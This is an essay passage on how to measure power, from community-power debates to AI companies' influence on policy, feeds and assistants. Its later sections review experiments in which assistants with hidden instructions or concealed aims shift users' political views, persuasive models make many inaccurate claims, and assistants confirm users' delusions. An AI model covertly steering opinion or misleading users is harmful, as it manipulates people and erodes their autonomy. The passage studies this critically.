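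Studies of who gets their way are difficult because they depend on what participants say. In *Basics of Studying Power*, Domhoff writes that who wins is the indicator closest to the formal definition of power, but also the hardest to use accurately. Parts of a decision may stay hidden, informants exaggerate or play down their roles, and memories fade. A study of how a government came to adopt an AI company's proposal would face all these problems.

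### When nobody needs to act

Dahl's formula understates power that takes effect without being used. Suppose legislators are considering a safety rule that a large AI company dislikes, and they expect the company to build its next data centre elsewhere if they pass the rule. The chance that they drop it is 0.95 if the company lobbies them, and still 0.90 if the company does nothing, because they already know what it wants. Dahl's M is the difference between these two probabilities, which is only 0.05.

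People adjust to what they think a powerful actor would do, without the actor having to do anything. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

Jack Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) addresses this problem by defining power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Under this definition, we compare a world in which the company dislikes the rule with one in which it does not mind. If the chance that legislators drop the rule is only 0.20 in the second world, the company's preference raises that chance by at least 0.70, even if the company never contacts them.

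Nagel's definition also does not count the chameleon as powerful, because the chameleon's position depends on the expected outcome and has no effect on it. But preferences are harder to observe than actions, and researchers cannot give a company new preferences to see whether the outcome changes. In practice, they have to compare many decisions on which the same actors wanted different things.

### Measuring lobbyists' success

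Researchers who study lobbying often do this by measuring *preference attainment*, or how close the final policy is to what each group wanted. They place the groups' positions, the original proposal and the outcome on a common scale. One version of the calculation is:

gain = distance from the group's ideal to the proposal − distance from its ideal to the outcome

Suppose AI laws are scored from 0 (no obligations on developers) to 100 (strict licensing). The government proposes a law at 60, one group wants 20, another wants 50, and the final law is at 45. The first group went from 40 points away to 25, a gain of 15, and the second went from 10 points away to 5, a gain of 5. A researcher who looked only at the final distance would think the second group was far more successful, even though the first gained more. But if parliament would have settled on 45 without hearing from either group,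 neither had any influence.

The method does not depend on how a group lobbied, so it can detect influence from private conversations and anticipated reactions that no researcher saw. However, it also counts luck as influence. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) discusses Mark Smith's study of 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a public position. The Chamber's success rate was fairly high, but Smith did not treat that as proof of influence. Gilens and Page point out that to infer influence from a success rate, a researcher would have to assume that groups choose their positions without regard to their chances of winning, and would also need to know what everyone else wanted.

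Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues came closer to meeting that second requirement in a study of 98 issues before Congress. They recorded the resources on each side and found a modest tendency for policy to favour the side with more. This is some evidence that resources matter, but it suggests that lobbying budgets would be a poor guide to who wins.

### Do average citizens have any influence?

Gilens and Page applied the same logic to the whole American public. Their study is one of the few attempts to measure whether a majority has influence, which the second part of Stead and Hobbs's definition requires. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among the "affluent" at the 90th percentile. They also scored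 how many powerful interest groups were for and against the change. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

The main result comes from comparing each group's apparent influence when it is modeled alone with its influence when the other two groups are included in the same statistical model. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so a group's coefficient is roughly the change in the probability of adoption as that group's support goes from its lowest value to its highest.

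| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

With the other two held constant, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. The chance was 18% if one in five affluent people favoured it and 45% if four in five did. In Gilens and Page's account, average citizens still often get what they want, but only because affluent people often want the same things.

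The results also bear on anticipated reactions. David Truman argued that officials respect even unorganised interests because the people they harm may organise and punish them. Mancur Olson replied that such groups often fail to form, since each person would rather leave the work to others. Gilens and Page found no sign that officials' fear of potential groups brought policy into line with what average citizens wanted.

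#### The re-analyses

The main difficulty is that the two income groups had very similar preferences, with a correlation of 0.94 in the raw data. Gilens and Page attributed part of this correlation to errors shared by both groups' survey answers, and their correction reduced it to 0.78. A correlation of r multiplies the variance of each group's estimated influence by 1/(1 − r²), which is 2.6 at 0.78 and 8.6 at 0.94, so the precision of the estimates depends a good deal on the correction.

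Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and found that it still estimated the coefficient as near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens's reply seriously weakens this finding. He argued that correlated preferences make estimates less precise but do not bias them, and that the reported margins of error already accounted for this. He also found that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated data sets, and that these had unusually weak links between average citizens' views and policy. Without that selection, and without a step that converted the outcomes to yes or no, the method produced near-zero estimates less than 1% of the time.

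It does not affect Bashir's simpler finding. The two income groups disagreed in 185 cases, and average citizens got their way in 47% of them. That hardly fits the claim that they generally lose to the affluent. But it isn't evidence of equal influence either, because chance alone would not have split the wins evenly. The government adopted about a third of the proposals, and average citizens were more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo. Suppose they opposed the change in 60% of the disagreements. If the government had ignored everyone and adopted a third of the proposals at random, average citizens would have won 53% of the time.

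Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, takes on Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points between income groups. Enns argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Four invented proposals show how:

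| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 38% |
| The affluent | 40% | 46% |
| The poor | 60% | 34% |
| The poor | 80% | 42% |

Within each pair, another 20 points of support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 8 points. But a straight line fitted to all four is flat, which wrongly suggests that the poor's support makes no difference. The line is flat because the proposals that the affluent like more have less support among the poor but, for some other reason, a better chance of adoption.

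Enns found the same pattern in the real data. When he allowed for the difference between the two kinds of proposal, the coefficient for people at the 10th income percentile rose from 0.02 to 0.33, while the coefficient for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. These coefficients are on a different scale from Gilens and Page's. But he found the corrected method unreliable, because in simulations where policy followed only the affluent, it still gave the poor a coefficient of about 0.31. He also found that Gilens and Page's model with all three groups was very sensitive to the correction for survey error. He concluded that the data cannot show whether policy responds to the poor or the middle.

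The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion, since proposals that the affluent like more than others do still have a better chance of becoming law. Enns answered that this need not be an advantage to the affluent. His article gives the example of a 1986 proposal to cut $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Only 17% of the affluent supported it, compared with 6% of the poor, so a better chance of passing would not have pleased most of the affluent.

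On Dahl's or Nagel's definition, Enns is right that a higher rate of adoption is influence only if the preferences caused it. But something made those proposals more likely to pass, so Gelman's question still needs an answer. Enns suggests that organised interests or the super-rich could be responsible. The data are weak evidence about the super-rich, because a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers might earn together in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page reply that the views of the top 2% correlate more closely with those of the top 10% than with those of the average person (0.91 against 0.69). The views of the affluent can therefore stand in for those of the well-off, but not for those of a few founders of AI companies, who may disagree with one another.

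Gilens had already argued in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to an earlier critique by Enns, that a group's influence over policy is different from how well policy matches its preferences. This matters for AI because a population could keep getting most of what it wanted while losing all influence over policy. A satisfaction survey would show no change until the people in charge wanted something different.

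### What a study of AI would need

To measure AI companies' influence this way, a researcher would need to know what the companies wanted before each decision. A company may say afterwards that it supported a law all along, so dated consultation responses, lobbying filings and draft amendments are better evidence. But a company that wants light rules might ask for none as a bargaining position. It might also endorse regulation in public while its trade association works to weaken the bill, and the researcher would have to decide which position to count as the company's.

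The study would also need a counterfactual. Comparing similar bills in different American states could help, if a company lobbied on some and not on others. But companies choose where to lobby. They will lose often and look weaker than they are if they concentrate on the bills most likely to pass against their wishes, and they will look stronger if they avoid bills they expect to lose on. An unexpected event that changes what a company wants without otherwise affecting the bill would be more informative, but such events are rare.

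Estimates of M are also imprecise when there are few decisions to compare. Suppose a government takes the step a company wants in 8 of the 20 cases where the company lobbies, and in 2 of the 20 where it does not. M is 0.3, as in Dahl's example, but the 95% margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so the true value could be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.55. The AI policy disputes of 2025 and 2026 include far fewer comparable decisions than the 1,779 that Gilens and Page had. And if the leading companies usually want the same thing, their separate influence will be as hard to estimate as that of the two income groups. A researcher might find that the industry is powerful without being able to tell whether one company or ten hold the power.

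Finally, the decisions studied have to be a fair sample. Gilens and Page acknowledge that pollsters ask about prominent issues, so their data under-represent narrow tax breaks and subsidies for one or two firms. For AI, the equivalents would be data-centre permits, procurement contracts and exemptions buried in long bills, where a company may face no organised opposition. A researcher who studied only prominent AI bills would probably underestimate corporate influence. Even a complete list of votes would leave out proposals that someone blocked before they reached a vote.

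## Finding out who sets the agenda

The New Haven committee approved almost everything Mayor Lee proposed, perhaps because it was weak, as Dahl thought. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) replied in *Two Faces of Power* that it might just as well have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. The record of decisions would look the same in both cases. Dahl himself had noted how skilfully Lee judged what the committee would accept.

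Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answered that Dahl had plenty of other evidence about the committee. He also pointed to the size of New Haven's urban renewal programme, which by 1966 was about $790 per resident, compared with an average of about $54 across American cities. A programme that large suggests that Mayor Lee was not timid. But if business leaders had wanted urban renewal all along, as Domhoff argues, Lee could be bold without ever opposing them.

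Bachrach and Baratz accepted much of the pluralists' case against Hunter but argued that the pluralists saw only one of power's two faces, the open contest over a decision. People also exercise power when they sustain values and procedures that keep awkward questions out of public life. They sometimes do this openly, as in fights in Congress over whether to end a debate. When they do it most successfully, their influence isn't visible in any decision on a particular issue. The people who benefit may not know that they dominate, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

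Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, used the term *nondecision-making* for cases where people don't raise an issue because they anticipate the reaction. If a council votes down a clean-air rule, researchers can study that decision, but they have none to study if campaigners never propose the rule because they know how the council and its friends would react. Their example came from research on a small town where school administrators had serious complaints but kept them to themselves, although nobody had ruled against them. Rural values prevailed in the town, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it settled everything unanimously.

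### Two steel towns

Matthew Crenson tried to explain an absence of this kind in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which examines why some American cities took up the problem of dirty air so much later than others. Lukes, who thinks the book a real advance in the study of power, describes its central comparison between Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago acted in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, while Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city.

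Crenson used East Chicago to estimate what Gary might have done under different conditions, which is the counterfactual that Dahl's formula requires. He then looked for what had held Gary back. US Steel seldom intervened. One campaigner remembered its executives agreeing sympathetically that air pollution was terrible, then doing nothing either way. The campaigner wished there had been a fight. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue off the agenda for years. When the threat of federal or state action finally forced the issue onto the agenda, the company influenced the content of the law, again without acting.

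Gary differed from East Chicago in both its employers and its party organisation, so comparing the two cities cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry kept quiet about pollution. Strong parties tended to hold the issue back, since clean air gives a party few favours to hand out, but they made it more likely to come up where industry seemed powerful. Cities preoccupied with industrial development also tended to ignore air pollution. This suggests that someone can keep one issue off the agenda by promoting another.

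The weak point in this evidence is that Crenson, like Hunter in Atlanta, relied on leaders' opinions about who was powerful. Leaders may consider industry powerful because nobody has challenged it, in which case industry's reputation for power is partly a result of the silence it is supposed to explain.

The people of Gary may also have cared more about their jobs than their air. Lukes acknowledges that the argument assumes pollution control would not necessarily cause unemployment. If residents kept quiet because they expected US Steel to retaliate with layoffs, the company had power over them. But if cleaner furnaces would have eliminated jobs whatever the company wanted, their silence was at least partly a choice between jobs and cleaner air.

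Even so, few studies connect the number of companies in a place with the questions its politicians take up. Crenson's result suggests a test for AI. Politicians in a region that depends on one company's data centres should be slower to take up complaints about noise or water use than politicians in a similar region with several operators.

### Which non-events count

Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, doubted that research on things that do not happen could ever be systematic. Every event has infinitely many alternatives, and he asked how anyone could decide which were significant. In a passage Lukes quotes, Polsby would count as significant the outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but not those that only an outside observer considered important.

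Wolfinger complained that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done research explicitly on nondecisions. He thought much of the necessary data was unobtainable and the rest would not support conclusions about who had power. He was especially critical of their 1970 book on Baltimore, which defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. By that definition, he said, decision-makers seem to make a nondecision every time they win. The book counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions, so it is hard to think of an appointment that would not count.

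Fear of other people's reactions can restrain elites too. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most leading business figures favoured a "right-to-work" law, which would have weakened the unions. They were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal failed.

Lukes answers Polsby and Wolfinger that the difficulty of showing power does not prove its absence. He asks for grounds for believing that people would otherwise have acted differently, and for a mechanism that stopped them. In *Comment*, Frey (1971) proposed much the same procedure. The researcher first uses theory and comparison to establish where people would be expected to try to raise an issue, and then looks for what prevented them. This deals with most of Polsby's objection, because the researcher starts from one expected event instead of an infinite list of possible ones. But the expectation may still be wrong, as Wolfinger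 replied, so the researcher also needs separate evidence of the mechanism.

Bachrach and Baratz thought such evidence was available, because researchers can observe both a grievance and the practices that hold it back. They added that when a suppressed issue breaks through, as the demands of Black Americans in the South had recently done, its opponents are likely to use those practices directly and consciously. That makes the period just after a breakthrough a good time to study the practices.

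People can also stay silent without being suppressed. Geoffrey Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept mixes covert control with a general bias in a community's values and procedures. Only covert control can be traced to particular people. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues, in *Rational choice and community power structures*, argue that pluralists and their radical critics both ignored collective action problems, such as the reluctance to organise that Olson described. If that is why nobody campaigns for clean air, the polluter may be lucky rather than powerful. Collective action problems cannot fully explain the delay in Gary, because the residents of East Chicago had the same problem and overcame it sooner. A researcher who studied only Gary could not have ruled out that explanation.

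### The power to propose

An actor who cannot keep a question off the agenda may still be able to choose which proposal people vote on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an agenda setter who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If a majority rejects it, the status quo continues. A local authority that asks voters to approve its budget is roughly in this position.

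Imagine policies on a scale from 0 to 100, with voters who care only about how far the result is from what they want. The median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side, wants m = 50. The status quo is q = 20 and the setter wants 100. The median voter, and with them a majority, will accept any proposal x that is closer to 50 than the status quo is:

|x − m| < |q − m|

In this example, the median voter's ideal policy is m = 50, the status quo is q = 20, and the agenda setter's ideal is 100. The status quo is 30 points from the median voter's ideal, so any proposal closer than that passes, which means anything between 20 and 80 (2m − q). The setter proposes 79.9 and wins. The policy's distance from the median voter's ideal falls from 30 points to 29.9, while its distance from the setter's ideal falls from 80 to 20.1.

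A study of who wins votes would class the median voter as powerful, since this voter was on the winning side and decided the result. The measure of lobbying success would also miss the setter's advantage if it took the setter's proposal as its starting point, because the proposal passed unchanged and the setter's measured gain would be zero. To detect the advantage, an analyst has to know what the setter wanted, what would have happened without a deal, and which proposals voters never saw, such as a proposal of 50, which would have easily beaten 79.9.

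| Status quo | Result | Median voter's distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just under 100 | almost 50 |
| 20 | just under 80 | almost 30 |
| 40 | just under 60 | almost 10 |
| 50 | 50, since no change can pass | 0 |
| 70 | 70, since the setter proposes nothing | 20 |

When the status quo is below 50, the setter gets more as the status quo gets worse for the voter. The same logic applies to contracts. A ministry that would have to suspend its services if it rejected an AI company's new terms would accept terms far from the ones it wanted, because the alternative is worse.

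On this scale, the setter cannot gain by proposing again, because the median voter would reject a further move away from 50. Setters can do much better when there is money to divide or several issues are open at once. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a broad class of such cases, a setter who can make one proposal after another always gets their favourite outcome, whatever the initial default. A simplified example with short-sighted voters shows how a sequence of proposals can achieve this. Three legislators have $33 each, and the setter, who has no vote, has $1.

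| | Legislator A | Legislator B | Legislator C | Setter | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $33 | $33 | $33 | $1 | |
| First proposal | $0 | $40 | $40 | $20 | B and C |
| Second proposal | $1 | $0 | $41 | $58 | A and C |
| Third proposal | $2 | $1 | $0 | $97 | A and B |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and all three legislators end up much poorer. Foreseeing this may not protect them, because the setter still wins in Ali and colleagues' model, where voters look ahead and the setter cannot make binding promises. Real legislators have defences that the model leaves out, such as replacing the setter.

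### Measuring agenda control in legislatures

Researchers who study real legislatures rarely know everyone's ideal policy this precisely, so they look for signs of agenda control in the votes. A common measure is a party's *roll rate*, the share of bills that pass even though most of the party's members vote against them. A majority party that controls the agenda should keep such bills from reaching the floor, so its roll rate should be close to zero.

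A low roll rate means little without an estimate of what it would have been under an open agenda. Suppose the median legislator is at 50, the median member of the majority party at 60 and the median member of the minority party at 30. Existing policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and under an open agenda somebody proposes moving each of them to 50 and the proposal passes. Most of the majority party will oppose the change if the existing policy is between 50 and 70, and most of the minority will oppose it if the policy is between 10 and 50. The roll rates are therefore 20% for the majority and 40% for the minority. If the majority blocks every bill it dislikes, its rate falls to zero. The minority's rate rises to 50%, because it still loses on 40 of every 100 potential bills, but only 80 now reach a vote.

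In this example, the evidence of agenda control is that the majority's roll rate falls from 20% to zero. If the majority party's median member were at 51, its roll rate under an open agenda would be only 2%, and researchers would struggle to tell an open agenda from a controlled one. They also have to guess how existing policies are distributed. Counting the bills that committees never released helps, but it misses those that nobody thought worth introducing.

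### Feeds, search answers and assistants

AI systems now help select what people see before any legislature becomes involved. Tumin and Edelmann (2025) point out in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* that these systems affect which stories a citizen's feed amplifies or buries and which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue. They argue that AI can exercise power before a decision arises. Their argument is conceptual, and measuring these effects requires experiments.

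Such an experiment has to measure both exposure (how much of what people see is about a topic) and salience (how important they think the topic is). Feeds are easier to study than steel towns in one respect, because an experimenter can create comparison groups by randomly assigning people to different rankings, while Crenson had to find a second city to compare.

Suppose 2,000 volunteers have feeds that normally devote 10% of posts to housing, and experimenters cut this to 2% for half of them. A month later, 14% of the people with the usual feed call housing the country's most important problem, compared with 11% of the others. Exposure has fallen by 8 percentage points and salience by 3, and the drop in salience has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points. So an experiment of this size could barely detect a change that would affect millions of people in a large country.

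The experiment could also underestimate what a company could do by changing everyone's feed. Volunteers who see fewer posts about housing still hear about it from neighbours, journalists and politicians whose feeds have not changed. A feed can also make housing seem urgent without changing people's opinions about which housing policies to support.

Assistants and search answers can act more like the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model than feeds do. A feed ranks posts that already exist, whereas an assistant may suggest three ways for a town to balance its budget and leave out a fourth. A councillor with little time and no better source might adopt a suggestion they would have rejected after seeing the full list. Unlike the voters in the model, though, the councillor can ask for more options or try another assistant.

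An audit of a feed would have to record both the posts that were eligible to appear and those that did. If 10% of eligible posts concern a strike but only 2% of the posts people see do, the strike gets a fifth of its share of eligible posts. That alone does not prove suppression, because users may have little interest in the strike. The auditor would also need each post's position, the version of the ranking system and any instructions from the company's staff. These records would help in applying Debnam's distinction, since a system trained to maximise clicks can rank a dull but important subject low without anyone intending it.

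An assistant has no list of eligible posts, so Polsby's objection applies fully, because every answer leaves out an infinite number of things. Auditors could apply his own criterion by collecting the questions that many residents have raised in petitions, lawsuits and council meetings. They could then ask the assistant about local problems hundreds of times in different words, count how often each question comes up, and compare the counts with those for rival assistants, as Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago. This comparison would be least informative when concentration was greatest, because if one company's assistant served almost everyone, or if the rivals all ran on the same model, auditors would have no independent assistant to compare it with.

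Personalised output makes an audit harder still. Test accounts do not have the histories of real users, and people who volunteer their data may not be typical users. If a system hides a topic from one user in 200, an audit of 300 randomly chosen users has a 22% chance of missing all of the affected users.

Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose that in one feed, 6% of the posts each resident sees are about a local pollution dispute. In another, the dispute takes up 60% of the posts seen by the tenth of residents who already care about it, and everyone else sees no posts about it. The average is 6% in both cases. Crenson feared that limits on the agenda would deny minorities the chance to grow into majorities, and the second feed would do this. To tell the two feeds apart, an auditor would need records of what each person saw, which companies have commercial and often legal reasons to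 keep private.

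## Detecting who shapes what people want

Crenson looked for complaints about dirty air that had failed to enter politics. Lukes argued in 1974, in a book he expanded in 2005, that power could also stop people from having the complaint at all. He thought Bachrach and Baratz made the same mistake as the pluralists, which was to assume that power requires a conflict, whether open or hidden. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Lukes on power* (2010), he answers that the most effective use of power prevents the conflict from arising. In his best-known formulation, quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013), he asks whether the supreme exercise of power is to get others "to have the desires you want them to have".

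Lukes had schooling, the news and ordinary upbringing in mind more than brainwashing. People who believe that their place in society is natural, or who cannot imagine a different one, have no reason to complain about it. If most people learned about AI policy from one company's assistant, they might come to see the company's preferred rules as common sense. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls cultural disempowerment by AI "self-concealing" because people notice losing a job but experience a change in their values as simply wanting something else.

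### Silence in an Appalachian valley

The main attempt to observe this kind of power is John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. A London-based company had bought much of the land in the late nineteenth century and still owned it in the 1970s. The residents were poor, the company paid little tax on its land, and strip mining was damaging the hillsides. Yet they seldom challenged the company.

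Gaventa used history and comparison to find out why. Miners in the area had gone on strike in the early 1930s, but employers and local officials broke the strikes. In Gaventa's account, people learned from defeats like this that protest was useless, so they stopped trying, and over time many came to accept the situation. He also studied a revolt inside the miners' union, in which reformers defeated its president, Tony Boyle, in 1972. Miners in and around the valley stayed loyal to Boyle, and Gaventa attributed this partly to their dependence on the union for pensions and medical care.

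James Scott's *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) suggests another explanation for silence. Scott argued that subordinate people often see through the ideas that justify their position, but pretend to accept them because dissent is dangerous. Researchers can help separate the two explanations by looking at what people do when control loosens. If people protest as soon as it is safe, they probably already had the grievance and kept quiet out of fear. If they stay quiet long after the danger has passed, power more likely shaped their beliefs. When community groups and outside supporters became active in the valley in the 1970s, some residents did challenge the company, and Gaventa thought they came to understand their grievances better as they acted. This fits a mixture of fear and shaped belief, but a study of one valley cannot show how much of each there was.

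### The problem of real interests

A researcher who claims that power prevented a grievance also has to claim that people would otherwise have had one. In 1974 Lukes put this in terms of interests, arguing that one party exercises power over another by affecting it in a way contrary to its interests, and that people can be mistaken about their "real interests". Critics asked who was entitled to decide this. If a resident of the valley says she is content and a visiting sociologist says she has been misled, the sociologist seems to be substituting his values for hers. The theory also becomes hard to refute if both protest and contentment count as evidence of domination.

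Lukes originally replied that real interests are the ones people would express if they could choose with relative autonomy. Researchers can look for evidence of this in abnormal times, when control weakens. His example was the Indian caste system. If the lowest castes had accepted their rank, it would be hard to explain why many converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism when they had the chance. These conversions do test whether the castes accepted their rank, though converts may have had other motives, and their new religious leaders may have shaped their wants in turn.

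He later conceded that power is a capacity, that power over others can serve their interests, that people have several interests that may conflict, and that no single list of real interests is final. What counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's framework and purpose, which the researcher has to defend. But he did not accept that his critics could avoid value judgements. *Power and luck* (2012), which he co-wrote, argues that every conception of power depends on a moral and political viewpoint, including those that political scientists present as purely analytic.

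### A weaker test

It is possible to measure part of what Lukes had in mind without deciding what anyone's real interests are. The researcher asks whether people's beliefs change with the aims of whoever controls their information, while the facts stay the same:

S = average belief if the controller wants X − average belief if the controller wants Y, given the same facts

Suppose a company's assistant answers residents' questions about a proposed data centre. Residents' average support is 62 out of 100 if the company wants the data centre and 50 if it wants the site left empty, although the plans and the water supply are identical. S is the difference, 12. For an honest teacher, S would be close to zero, because pupils' beliefs would follow the evidence regardless of what the teacher hoped they would think. The test applies Nagel's definition of power to beliefs instead of decisions.

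S does not measure whether the influence harms anyone. A health service that persuades people to take a useful vaccine could have a high S. The test also misses systems that change what people want without anyone intending it, such as a feed that maximises clicks. If a company's aims never change, researchers have nothing to compare, so they have to vary the aims themselves.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant, without telling them which. All three assistants ran on GPT-3.5 with different hidden instructions. Participants used them to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was.

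The published estimates compare each biased assistant with the neutral one, but subtracting one estimate from the other compares the two biased assistants directly, as the weaker test requires. For Democrats considering a conservative cause, the coefficients are 0.98 with the conservative assistant and −0.85 with the liberal one. The difference of 1.83 means the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about six times as high with the conservative assistant as with the liberal one. For the other combinations of party and topic, the odds were about three to four times as high. These figures are rough because only about 50 people from each party used each assistant.

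Participants also divided a city budget among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative assistant cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The bias influenced people who noticed it about as much as those who did not. The neutral assistant also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal topics, so even an assistant that its makers consider neutral cannot be treated as a baseline of no influence.

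An assistant can also influence people who never ask it anything. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the tool's users ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. This was true even of people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

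Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that researchers tried warning people about the bias both before and after they wrote, and that it did not help. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning offered some protection when people saw it before talking with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. People may find it easier to resist an argument than a suggested end to their own sentence, though the two studies also used different warnings.

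### How far AI can move opinion

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The estimated shift was 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

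The experiments also tested whether persuasive power depends on having the largest model. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers then built a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies improved a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Shares of compute are therefore a poor guide to who can persuade, although a company with better training methods could still have a considerable advantage.

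Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide many facts, but the most persuasive models were often less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. When the researchers limited AI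 to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply in a few minutes.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots concealed their purpose while trying to get people to sign real petitions. The chatbots persuaded some people to sign, but the fact-filled conversations that work best for changing opinions were less effective at getting people to act.

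### From the study to ordinary life

These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

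The participants were also paid volunteers. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot, which Hackenburg and colleagues call perhaps the most important limit on their findings. But someone who uses an assistant every day could be exposed to its influence hundreds of times a year, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI over time, notes that chat records are much closer to ordinary life than experiments are. However, it is hard to tell from these records what caused a change, and companies own most of them.

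*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses such records, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This raises Lukes's problem again, because a transcript seldom reveals someone's authentic values. The paper therefore mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands over moral decisions to it.

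Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of harm was rarer. People showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who later regrets following an assistant's advice may never tell the assistant. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

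In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received positive ratings more often than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Satisfaction scores would therefore miss some of the cases that matter most, much as Lukes would expect.

The rates depend on classifications by another Claude model. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). This is a lenient standard, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it unless the human rating was "severe".

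It is also difficult to get from conversations to people. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year. If severe cases occur at random, the share of people who have at least one in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the same few people account for all of them, the share could be as low as one in 1,300. The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth.

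Even a complete count of affected people would not measure the concentration of power. If a thousand people acquire unrelated delusions, nobody gains control over them. But an assistant that slightly favoured its owner's preferred policy in every answer could have a large political effect without producing a single severe case. The study covers only one company's assistant and was not designed to detect such a slant.

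### An estimate for one assistant

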